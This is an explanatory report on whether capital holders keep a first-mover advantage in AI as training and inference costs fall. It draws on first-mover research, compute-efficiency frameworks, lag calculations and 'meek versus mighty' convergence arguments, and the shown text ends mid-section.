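# First-mover advantage for capital holders in AI, and whether AI capabilities can be contained as costs fall

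## The question and the ideas it rests on

First-mover advantage is the benefit a firm gains by entering a new market early (Lieberman, *First Mover Advantage*, 2010). In artificial intelligence (AI), it matters most for companies and governments that already hold capital, meaning productive assets other than labour, such as chips, data centres and software, and the money that buys them. They can buy computing power, develop new capabilities before others do, and reinvest what those capabilities earn. Two processes work against them. The cost of reproducing any given capability falls as chips and methods improve, and techniques spread to other developers, which economists call diffusion. It is therefore uncertain how long an early lead lasts, and whether anyone can keep a powerful capability within a small group as its cost falls.

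### One capability and three kinds of lead

In late 2025 the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that could work as an agent on long software tasks, running commands, reading the results and correcting its own errors. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the "agentic era" of AI from this model because it was reliable enough to work unattended. OpenAI's flagship of the same period, GPT-5.2, scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the study's tests of coding, research and office tasks. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone could download, passed Opus 4.5 on the same tests 4.8 months after Opus 4.5 was released.

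Anthropic lost sole possession of that level of ability in under five months, yet Cloutier and colleagues estimate that it added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue after May 2025, when it put its coding tool, Claude Code, on general release. Revenue is a source of wealth, though not the same thing. Anthropic also stayed ahead. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, led a widely used index with 368 points. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Anthropic's previous model had reached 64 days before Kimi's release.

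In this report, "lead" can mean three things. The first is a position at the frontier, which is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date. This position is relative, so the leader has to keep improving to hold it. The second is a share of wealth, which depends on what customers pay and who owns the firms and the chips. The third is sole possession of one fixed capability, which ends when a second actor has it.

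A company can keep any of them after losing another. Anthropic kept the frontier after others had matched each of its earlier models, and its revenue grew even though a competitor's model scored higher on the tests. A company can also possess a model without earning income from it, as OpenAI did during the 218 days between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. Which model is at the frontier depends on the measure used. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, outscored Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, but on Raschka's index it was 95 days behind the best closed models when it came out.

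### What the money buys

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively small program that applies them. During training, chips process enormous quantities of text, and later practice problems, and adjust the weights slightly at each step. The developer pays for training before the model earns anything. Each answer from the finished model costs far less to produce, but the total cost of running it grows with the number of users and the time the model spends on each request.

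The cost of training or running a model is largely the cost of compute, the computing operations involved, which is measured in operations (FLOP) or in money. Manufacturers sell chips and cloud companies rent them by the hour, so a rich firm can turn money into compute much more dependably than into good ideas. It can then train a larger model, train for longer, or let the model make more attempts at each problem. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) name data and talent alongside compute as the key inputs. They also find economies of scale, which may push the market towards a few firms. These economies arise because training costs the same whether a model serves a thousand customers or a hundred million.

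Capability depends on methods as well as spending. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. If better methods double it relative to a base year, 10²⁵ operations achieve what required 2 × 10²⁵ in that year, so the effective compute is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. These improvements let more actors reach a fixed level of performance (the access effect) and let every budget, including the largest, buy more performance (the performance effect).

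The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad illustrates what followers get when a model's weights become public. In July, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal result. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that also solved five, according to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The model is a 689-gigabyte download under the permissive Apache 2 licence (Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*). Anyone can download, run and modify such an "open-weight" model, and its maker cannot recall the copies on other people's machines.

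A hobbyist can download the same weights that DeepSeek uses, but has nothing like the computing power DeepSeek has to run them at full strength. For each of the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues had the model write 64 candidate proofs and check each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. The model then revised the best candidates for up to 16 rounds, with as many as 512 new proofs in a round. Hosting companies narrow this gap in computing power by running models for paying customers. One of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

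### The economics of moving first

Economists and marketing scholars studied early leads long before language models existed. The standard account is Lieberman and Montgomery's (1988) research review, *First-Mover Advantages*. They traced the pioneer's benefits to technological leadership, early control of scarce assets, and the costs buyers face when they switch sellers. They set these benefits against those of entering later.

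Technological leadership comes from experience, patents, or winning a research race. OpenAI had it in September 2024 with o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering. Downloadable models took about eight and a half months to catch up on the tests of Cloutier and colleagues. In a later chapter, *First-Mover/Pioneer Strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) warn that such leads are hard to hold where technology moves fast, because rivals get more chances to leap ahead.

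Scarce assets in AI include advanced chips, electricity and experienced researchers. OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, known for his poker-playing programs, was one of the early signs that it was working on reasoning. But researchers can leave, and some who left Meta helped found the French company Mistral, which had a strong downloadable model by December 2023. Lieberman observed that taking resources early seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

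Switching costs arise when a customer has trained staff, written software or built habits around one product. A programming team that has arranged its work around Claude Code would have to redo some of that work to move to Kimi. The SemiAnalysis staff kept using Claude Fable 5 daily although Kimi K3 scored higher on their own tests. They credit Anthropic's better products and the imperfection of benchmarks, so lock-in explains at most part of their choice. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects to the list, meaning that a product gains value as more people use it.

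The follower saves money by free-riding on the pioneer's work. The clearest example in AI is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs and gets some of the benefit of research it did not pay for. Imitation was also cheaper than invention in older industries, but still costly. Edwin Mansfield's 1981 research, which Lieberman and Montgomery cite, found that copying a patented innovation cost about 65 percent of what the pioneer spent, and that competitors copied 60 percent of such innovations within four years.

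Followers also learn which approaches work. Once o1 was out, every laboratory knew that long reasoning worked and could spend heavily on it without the earlier risk that it would not. DeepSeek's R1, an early follower, began only 12.1 points behind o1 on the SemiAnalysis scale, compared with an equivalent gap of 35.8 points at the start of the previous era.

Lieberman and Montgomery named abrupt changes in technology and incumbent inertia, meaning established firms' difficulty in adapting, as two further openings for latecomers. Both appear in the move from reasoning models to agents. While OpenAI and Google competed for the top scores on reasoning tests, Anthropic was making Claude the default coding agent. Cloutier and colleagues call OpenAI's rival product, Codex, crude by comparison and say the company was busy with side projects such as web browsers. This looks more like inattention than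 the classic form of inertia, in which a firm holds back a new product to protect sales of an old one.

Capital can help a firm survive such breaks. Samsung was the first to enter successive generations of memory chips, earned high profits in each while it had few competitors, and invested the money in the next generation. Lieberman and Montgomery use the case to show why it is hard to tell whether entering first made a firm successful, or whether the firm already had the skills and money that let it both enter first and succeed.

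### How often pioneers kept their lead

By the 1980s many researchers regarded the pioneer's advantage as close to a law. Much of their evidence came from PIMS, a database in which managers reported on their own businesses. Pioneers in the database held an average market share of 29 percent, and almost half led their markets. Golder and Tellis (1993) argued in *Pioneer Advantage* that a database of existing businesses leaves out pioneers that failed, and that managers of a successful firm may come to believe it was first. In PIMS, 52 percent of firms classed themselves as pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

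Golder and Tellis used sources written while each market was forming. They drew usable information from 450 articles and 125 books on about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and defined the market pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new category. Their main figures cover 36 categories: 17 fairly recent consumer goods, 12 from a magazine's list of brands known for their long leadership, and seven chosen because they contained a well-known pioneer. The last two groups should have favoured pioneers. The other 14 categories, including soap and flour, were too old for anyone to identify the first seller.

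| | Market pioneers, Golder and Tellis | Early leaders, Golder and Tellis | Pioneers in PIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% | Failures left out |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% | 29% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% | Almost half |

Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand name had ended, and only four still led their categories. In categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. Chux sold disposable nappies in 1950, eleven years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers in 1975, six years before IBM.

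Much of the gap with earlier work comes from whether failed brands are counted. A failed brand has a market share of zero, so removing the 17 failures spreads the same total over 19 firms instead of 36 and raises the average from 10 percent to 19 percent. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the remaining difference to earlier studies misidentifying the pioneers. The firms they call early leaders, those with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly, closely resemble the "pioneers" of the older studies, but they entered an average of 13 years after the true pioneers.

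The result depends on how one defines a market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant into copying machines, but Lieberman and Montgomery object that it was a pioneer because it was the first to sell plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis fairly replied that if every subcategory counts as a market, every leader is a pioneer of something and no evidence could refute the theory. In any case, reclassifying Xerox would raise the number of pioneers still in the lead from four to five.

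A more serious limit is that these studies measured market share and survival, and a pioneer may have made good money before failing. Boulding and Christen (2003), whom Lieberman and Montgomery cite, found that pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterwards. Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well" (*How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, UCLA Anderson Review, 2026).

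The same research offers capital holders some reassurance. Golder and Tellis thought the early leaders succeeded because they spotted an opportunity and committed large resources. If that holds for AI, arriving first protects a company less than being able to spend heavily once the right approach is clear. However, nappies and copiers are very different from language models, and their markets changed over years, while AI changes over months.

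### Delaying a capability and preventing its spread

Containment means keeping a capability within a chosen group of actors. A company may attempt it by refusing to release a model, and a government by restricting chips. Having the most advanced AI or a large amount of capital does not guarantee that a group can keep others from getting the same capability.

A restriction can delay the spread of a capability without preventing it. Suppose that reproducing a capability costs $100 million today, that the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year, and that a group has $1 million to spend. The cost has to fall a hundredfold before the group can afford it, which takes log 100 ÷ log 3 years, or a little over four. Now suppose a restriction meant to keep the group out makes everything ten times more expensive for it. This delays the group by log 10 ÷ log 3 years, or about two more, but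 doesn't stop it from getting the capability. To keep the group out for good, the tenfold multiplier would have to triple every year, or costs would have to stop falling while they were still out of the group's reach.

The calculation assumes that outsiders must reproduce the work themselves. If any member of the circle publishes its model's weights or has them stolen, outsiders pay only to run the model, so containment depends on every member keeping its weights secret.

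Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that durable leads in AI are an illusion, and that countries lose more than they gain by giving up safety rules to win one. His evidence includes a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The narrowing gap is a good reason to doubt that an advantage at the frontier will last. It is weaker evidence about containment, because it compares leading systems that are both improving and does not track how any single capability spreads from its first holder to the next.

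A delay may still be worth having, for instance if defenders use it to fix the software that a new model can break into. Recent lags suggest roughly how much time they would have. Several major downloadable models were two to six months behind in Raschka's comparison, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. Both figures measure the lag behind public models. If a company had kept its model private, its lead would have started earlier, and its rivals could not have learned from the model's answers.

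## How falling costs widen access while the biggest spenders stay ahead

Developers behind the frontier now match the best AI models of a few months earlier, yet the companies that spend most on compute are still ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes both patterns to the fact that training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper for large and small developers alike.

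### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware, so b = H(i). Those operations produce a level of performance p, which depends on the algorithms, so p = A(b). Combining these gives p = A(H(i)), which they call compute investment efficiency. Performance here means a technical measure, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is something people can do with the model, such as finding an error in a program.

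Over time, a dollar buys more computing power, and the same amount of computing power trains a better model. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

On a graph of performance against investment, the curve slopes upwards because more money buys more performance, and each gain in efficiency lifts the whole curve. A developer who wants a fixed level of performance can then reach it at a lower cost, which is the access effect, while a developer with a fixed budget gets better performance, which is the performance effect. Large developers benefit from the same shift, so a better training method does not by itself help small developers overtake them.

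Some techniques don't help developers at every level of spending. In an essay written soon after DeepSeek released R1, the research organisation Epoch AI pointed out that distillation mostly produces an access effect, meaning that it helps developers reach a level that a stronger model has already reached. DeepSeek's V3, by contrast, matched comparable models on about a tenth of their training compute through changes to the model's design, which should also help the largest training runs.

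### Three actors and Capability X

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three actors. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a big company that builds AI into its products, spends a good deal but does not try to lead. A compute-limited actor, such as an academic group or a hobbyist, has very little to spend. Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay fixed, that all three actors benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, and that each can use only the models it trains itself.

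A model acquires "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first, nobody can afford to train such a model. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one without increasing its budget, followed by the secondary actor and eventually the academic group. By then the large investor is well past X. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the work, Heim and Pilz show the large investor reaching a second and more dangerous capability, Y, by the time the secondary actor reaches X. They call the interval before many others can reproduce a capability the critical period.

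The large investor is therefore no longer the only one with X, but it is still at the frontier. The framework doesn't cover the investor's share of wealth, because it doesn't include prices or customers.

Thresholds make the critical period more valuable. Performance improves smoothly, but usefulness can rise sharply over a narrow range of performance. Language models trained on little compute struggle to write a coherent sentence, but with somewhat more they write well enough to run a chatbot. Pilz and colleagues give three-digit addition as another example. The leader's model and the follower's are about equally useless for a task until the leader crosses the threshold, and then the leader may have the whole market until further efficiency gains let others in. Claude Opus 4.5's ability to work unattended looks like an example of this.

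The leader's advantage also depends on whether better performance remains valuable. If performance beyond some level stopped being useful, the others could catch up. But even a small lead would be valuable in a contest where only the winner profits.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Early estimates of algorithmic progress came from image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of about 2.5 a year. For language models, Epoch AI's essay gave a factor of about three a year, excluding improvements made after the main stage of training.

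In the more recent *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher rate, with the training compute needed for a given capability falling about sixfold each year. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This let them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

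They then separated the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Models within each of three Meta Llama families share a training recipe but differ in compute, so comparing them indicates how much compute alone raises capability. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among frontier models, capability also rose by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained. Producing that gain with compute alone would have required about six times as much compute each year, or e^(0.297/0.168).

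The uncertainty is large because the result depends exponentially on that first number. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

A follower can save even more if the leader used compute inefficiently. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum analysis from December 2025, compares the compute first needed to reach a capability with what later models needed to match it, and estimates that the requirement falls 16- to 60-fold a year. One critic replied that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive the result, because their developers are widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient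 methods. That is a sound objection to using the estimate as a measure of algorithmic progress, but a developer trying to match Grok 3 still gets the larger saving. It is a one-time gain, and a follower of a more efficient leader should not expect it.

Chips improve more slowly than algorithms. According to the estimate that Pilz and colleagues use, operations per dollar doubled about every two years, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with the sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, this cuts the cost of training to a fixed capability by a factor of about 8.4 each year.

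Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, on fewer than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI had already used more than 10²⁵ to train GPT-4 in a run that ended in 2022, so four years of progress took less than a tenfold increase in the size of a single run. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

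OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that may point to a recent acceleration. They show pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

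Loss falls when a company spends more on training as well as when it finds better methods, so the acceleration does not show that algorithmic efficiency now improves seven times as fast. To explain the timing, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem in about March 2026, applied all the research it had accumulated at once and then enlarged its training runs. If so, part of the acceleration came from a backlog of research that OpenAI can apply only once.

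Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises on problems. Two broad capability indices show no break to match the one in the loss data, according to a METR note summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Sixfold therefore remains a reasonable central figure, though it may be too low for 2026.

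### How long a follower has to wait

The framework's original assumptions lead to a simple formula. Let R be the leader's budget divided by the follower's, and let g be the factor by which the cost of a fixed capability falls each year. Like the group with $1 million in the earlier example, the follower has to wait until the cost has fallen R-fold. This happens when g^lag = R, so:

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

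If g = 8.4 and the leader has ten times the follower's budget, the follower lags by 2.30 / 2.13 years, or about 13 months. A group with a thousandth of the leader's budget lags by 39 months. Each further tenfold difference in budget adds another 13 months, so the leader must spend more and more for each additional month of exclusive possession.

Over those 13 months, the leader's effective compute also grows tenfold on an unchanged budget. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about 0.39 points, while GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 points apart. Both actors keep improving, but the 0.39-point gap between them remains as long as their budgets don't change.

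Training budgets have grown. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4, so the cost nearly tripled each year if the two models are dated three years apart. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new computing capacity for AI is doubling every nine months worldwide, or growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, although part of that growth comes from better chips.

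Suppose both budgets triple every year. The follower now gains from its growing budget as well as from falling costs, so g in the formula becomes 3 × 8.4, or 25.2, and the lag shrinks to about nine months. When all budgets grow at the same rate, faster growth therefore shortens the time during which only the leader has each capability.

The result reverses if only the leader's budget triples. After two years the leader outspends the follower 90 to one, and the follower needs about 25 months to match a capability the leader reaches then. Each later year adds six months to the lag. Pilz and colleagues consider unequal growth more realistic, because large investors have historically raised their spending much faster than others.

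Developers do not share improvements equally either. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy has since extended to outside assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

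A fixed delay in learning new methods adds only a limited amount to a follower's lag. If the follower gets every algorithmic improvement six months late but benefits from cheaper chips on time, its lag grows by about five months and then holds steady. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year for the leader and only threefold for the follower, the lag widens with each new capability.

| Assumptions, for a starting budget ratio of 10 | Lag |
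|---|---|
| Constant budgets, equal improvements | 13 months |
| Both budgets triple every year | 9 months |
| Only the leader's budget triples; it reaches the capability after two years | 25 months |
| Constant budgets; the follower learns each method six months late | 18 months |
| Constant budgets; the follower's algorithms improve threefold a year; the leader reaches the capability after two years | 31 months |

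Some inequality of this sort seems likely even without secrets, because many algorithmic improvements help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and are useful only in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of a model for each word, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of four in a run of 10²⁵. A small developer could know the full design and still get almost none of the benefit. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether it varies.

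Large spenders can also test more ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. With the same researchers, ten times the compute would then make progress about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions. The model includes compute as well as labour because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

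All these lags are illustrations. They leave out copying, which lets a follower skip much of the cost, and they depend heavily on g. The 13-month lag becomes almost seven years at the lowest value of g in Ho and colleagues' range and six and a half months at the highest. The formula also gives the spending ratio for a given lag. The six-month lag at the upper end of Raschka's range for several major downloadable models would imply that the leader spent only about three times as much as the follower. If the true ratio is much higher, copying or unusually efficient work by the followers must account for the difference.

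### The price of running a model

Most people who use an AI capability pay for a model's answers or run downloaded weights on rented chips. They never train a model, so the cost of running one matters more to them than the cost of training one.

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games since 2023. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put this at four times the pace of the fall in DNA sequencing costs and six times that of computing costs. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04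 cents a question.

Costs fall fastest while a capability is new, by about 66 percent a quarter, and more slowly after roughly two years. Benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because some developers train their models with the tests in mind and test scores are an imperfect guide to useful work.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found a slower decline, between five- and tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025, and tried to separate its causes. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all the most cost-effective models and 4.6-fold among the open-weight ones, whose prices should stay close to the cost of the chips because hosting companies compete. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 to account for cheaper hardware leaves a factor of about three, which the paper attributes to better algorithms.

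They attribute the difference between open and closed models partly to sellers accepting lower profit margins. The difference was much larger on a set of competition mathematics problems, where prices fell 11.7-fold a year overall and 4.7-fold among open-weight models. The samples are small and the margins of error wide. But to the extent that competition lowered prices, customers gained at the sellers' expense, which affects who earns money from AI even if nobody's position at the frontier changes.

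Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models were often larger and reasoned for longer before answering. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that harder tasks often need more steps however good the model is. A developer cannot spread the cost of those steps over its users as it can with the cost of training. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best performance may narrow to people and organisations with large budgets, even as older capabilities become almost free.

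A falling price does not mean that a follower has caught up. OpenAI made both o3 and the model that matched it at a tiny fraction of its price. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, because those companies also learn to supply last year's capability cheaply. He is right that leaders can compete at the low end, but they may have to accept very low margins once several firms offer the same capability.

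### Why cheaper training can raise total spending

Epoch AI's essay argues that AI companies will need more chips as training gets cheaper, though many commentators predicted the opposite when DeepSeek trained V3 so cheaply. Whether spending rises or falls depends on how much more companies buy when the price drops. If the cost of a unit of effective compute halves and companies buy three times as much, they spend 50 percent more.

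Economists measure this response by the elasticity of substitution, or how readily buyers switch to something that has become relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, a fall in the price of AI raises its share of the economy's spending. In the standard model with a constant elasticity σ, that share changes in proportion to the price raised to the power (1 − σ), as long as AI is a small part of the economy. After an 8.4-fold fall in price, the share would rise about 2.9-fold if σ were 1.5 and shrink by the same factor if σ were 0.5.

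Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect a high elasticity. Better algorithms raise the performance a developer can expect from a very large training run, so a run that was not worth its cost may become profitable. Cheaper and better AI can also replace other inputs, especially human labour, so businesses may move money from wages to AI services. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, so greater efficiency does not necessarily reduce spending. But this doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, since investors might have spent more anyway as AI became more promising.

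Supporters of the same conclusion often invoke the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. The essay treats the analogy with caution. More efficient use of water has often led people to consume more of it, but better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money, and in modern energy markets the extra consumption is usually too small to cancel the saving.

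The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, after inflation. Spending on computers in the United States rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about one percent in 2000, but that share then declined even as computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that demand may have become saturated, since a person with one good phone has little use for a second.

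AI spending could level off in the same way if AI were still used mainly to answer routine questions. Spending could rise much further if AI could do most jobs, because wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy, while computing hardware accounted for about 0.6 percent when the essay appeared. Even then, higher total spending would keep a new capability exclusive to the leader for longer only if the leader's budget grew faster than its followers' budgets.

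## Whether extra spending keeps buying a lead

If the leader's budget grows faster than its followers' budgets, the followers fall further behind in time. The lead may still lose value, because each further increase in compute improves a model by less. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that these diminishing returns will bring "meek" models, those trained or run on a small budget, close in ability to expensive ones.

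### How the gap opens and closes

The argument starts from pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. A model takes part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A better model has a lower loss, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

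Gundlach and colleagues use a published scaling law, an equation that researchers fitted to many training runs. It relates the loss L to the number of operations C used in training:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model. Compute affects only the first term, the reducible loss. Each doubling of compute removes about ten percent of the remaining reducible loss, so each brings a smaller absolute improvement than the one before.

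Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. The follower spends $1,000 on every new model from then on. Better algorithms multiply the effective compute of both developers by 2.8 each year, and better hardware multiplies it by 1.4. These are slower gains than the more recent estimates in the previous section. The leader also multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. Both start with a reducible loss of 0.85, so after t years the gap between them is:

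gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Follower's reducible loss, as a multiple of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 19 |

The gap in loss between the leader and the follower peaks after about 3.3 years. It widens until then because the leader's loss falls faster. It then narrows because the leader has little reducible loss left, while the follower still has plenty. In year ten the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the follower but has a smaller advantage in loss than in year one, when it spent less than four times as much.

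The timing of the peak depends on the assumptions. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the gap peaks sooner, after 2.4 years, and at a lower level, about 0.15. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls much more slowly as compute grows, the peak comes after nine or ten years. These years are counted from when the follower's budget was enough to train the best model in the world, which for $1,000 was about 2017. For a budget like that of GPT-2, which cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, the modeled peak falls in the early to middle 2020s. A research brief on the work, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), suggests that the biggest advantages of huge training budgets may already have arrived.

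On the same assumptions, however, the follower falls further behind when the gap is measured in time. It needs 1.93 years to match each year of the leader's progress, so it reaches the leader's year-ten loss only in year 19. The convergence argument therefore implies that the leader's position at the frontier will be worth less, not that the leader will lose it. That conclusion holds only if a small difference in loss means a small difference in usefulness.

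Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need, on average, to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a five percent chance of error. The number of tokens required is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss between the models. When the gap is at its peak, the observer needs 13 tokens. In year ten it needs 30, or roughly two dozen words, so by this standard the models are still easy to tell apart, though a human reader would need far more text.

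### What prices and model sizes show

Gundlach and colleagues expect faster convergence for people who only run models. They assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold each year, so a user with a fixed budget per token can run a model that is effectively nine times larger. Training compute rises with roughly the square of a model's size, so this corresponds to about 81 times as much training compute. The user's gains stop once the budget covers the best model available.

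Their price data fit this prediction. They compared the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The cheap models closed much of the gap, even though the expensive ones could do more reasoning. Thinner profit margins may explain part of this narrowing, as with the price falls in the previous section.

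The evidence on training is weaker. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a rough substitute, which limited them to open models. By this measure, the gap between small and large models seemed to be constant or growing. That alone does not contradict the theory, because models with seven billion parameters were at the frontier as recently as 2023 and the theory predicts a peak for them around 2027. But the largest observed gap on MMLU-Pro came in 2023 and 2024, too early for the training model to explain. Gundlach and colleagues call these data inconclusive.

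Exam scores can also understate the leader's advantage. No model can score above 100 percent, so cheap models will approach the leader's score once the leader is near the top, even if the leader is still improving at work the exam doesn't cover.

### Meek and mighty metrics

Several of the same researchers took up this problem a year later. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether models converge depends on how one measures their performance. They consider any measure P that rises smoothly with compute C, or at least never falls. Two developers start with the same compute, C₀, and multiply it every year by a and by b respectively, where b is larger. A metric is "meek" if, for every such pair of growth rates, the gap eventually disappears:

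P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t grows

All other metrics are "mighty". On a mighty metric, the gap may keep growing or settle at a constant size, but the leader retains some advantage.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that every bounded metric is meek. If performance has an upper limit, both developers approach the same limit, and the leader only gets close to it first. Accuracy on a fixed test is one example. Loss is another, because it has a minimum.

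For metrics without an upper limit, the boundary between meek and mighty is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A metric that grows more slowly than this is meek, and one that grows at least as fast is mighty, provided its growth is reasonably regular. This is because the logarithms of the two developers' compute are t × log a + log C₀ and t × log b + log C₀, which both grow steadily, and their ratio approaches log b ÷ log a. When the logarithm is taken again, the difference between the developers therefore approaches a constant. With the growth rates in the table, the ratio approaches 1.93 and the difference approaches 0.66.

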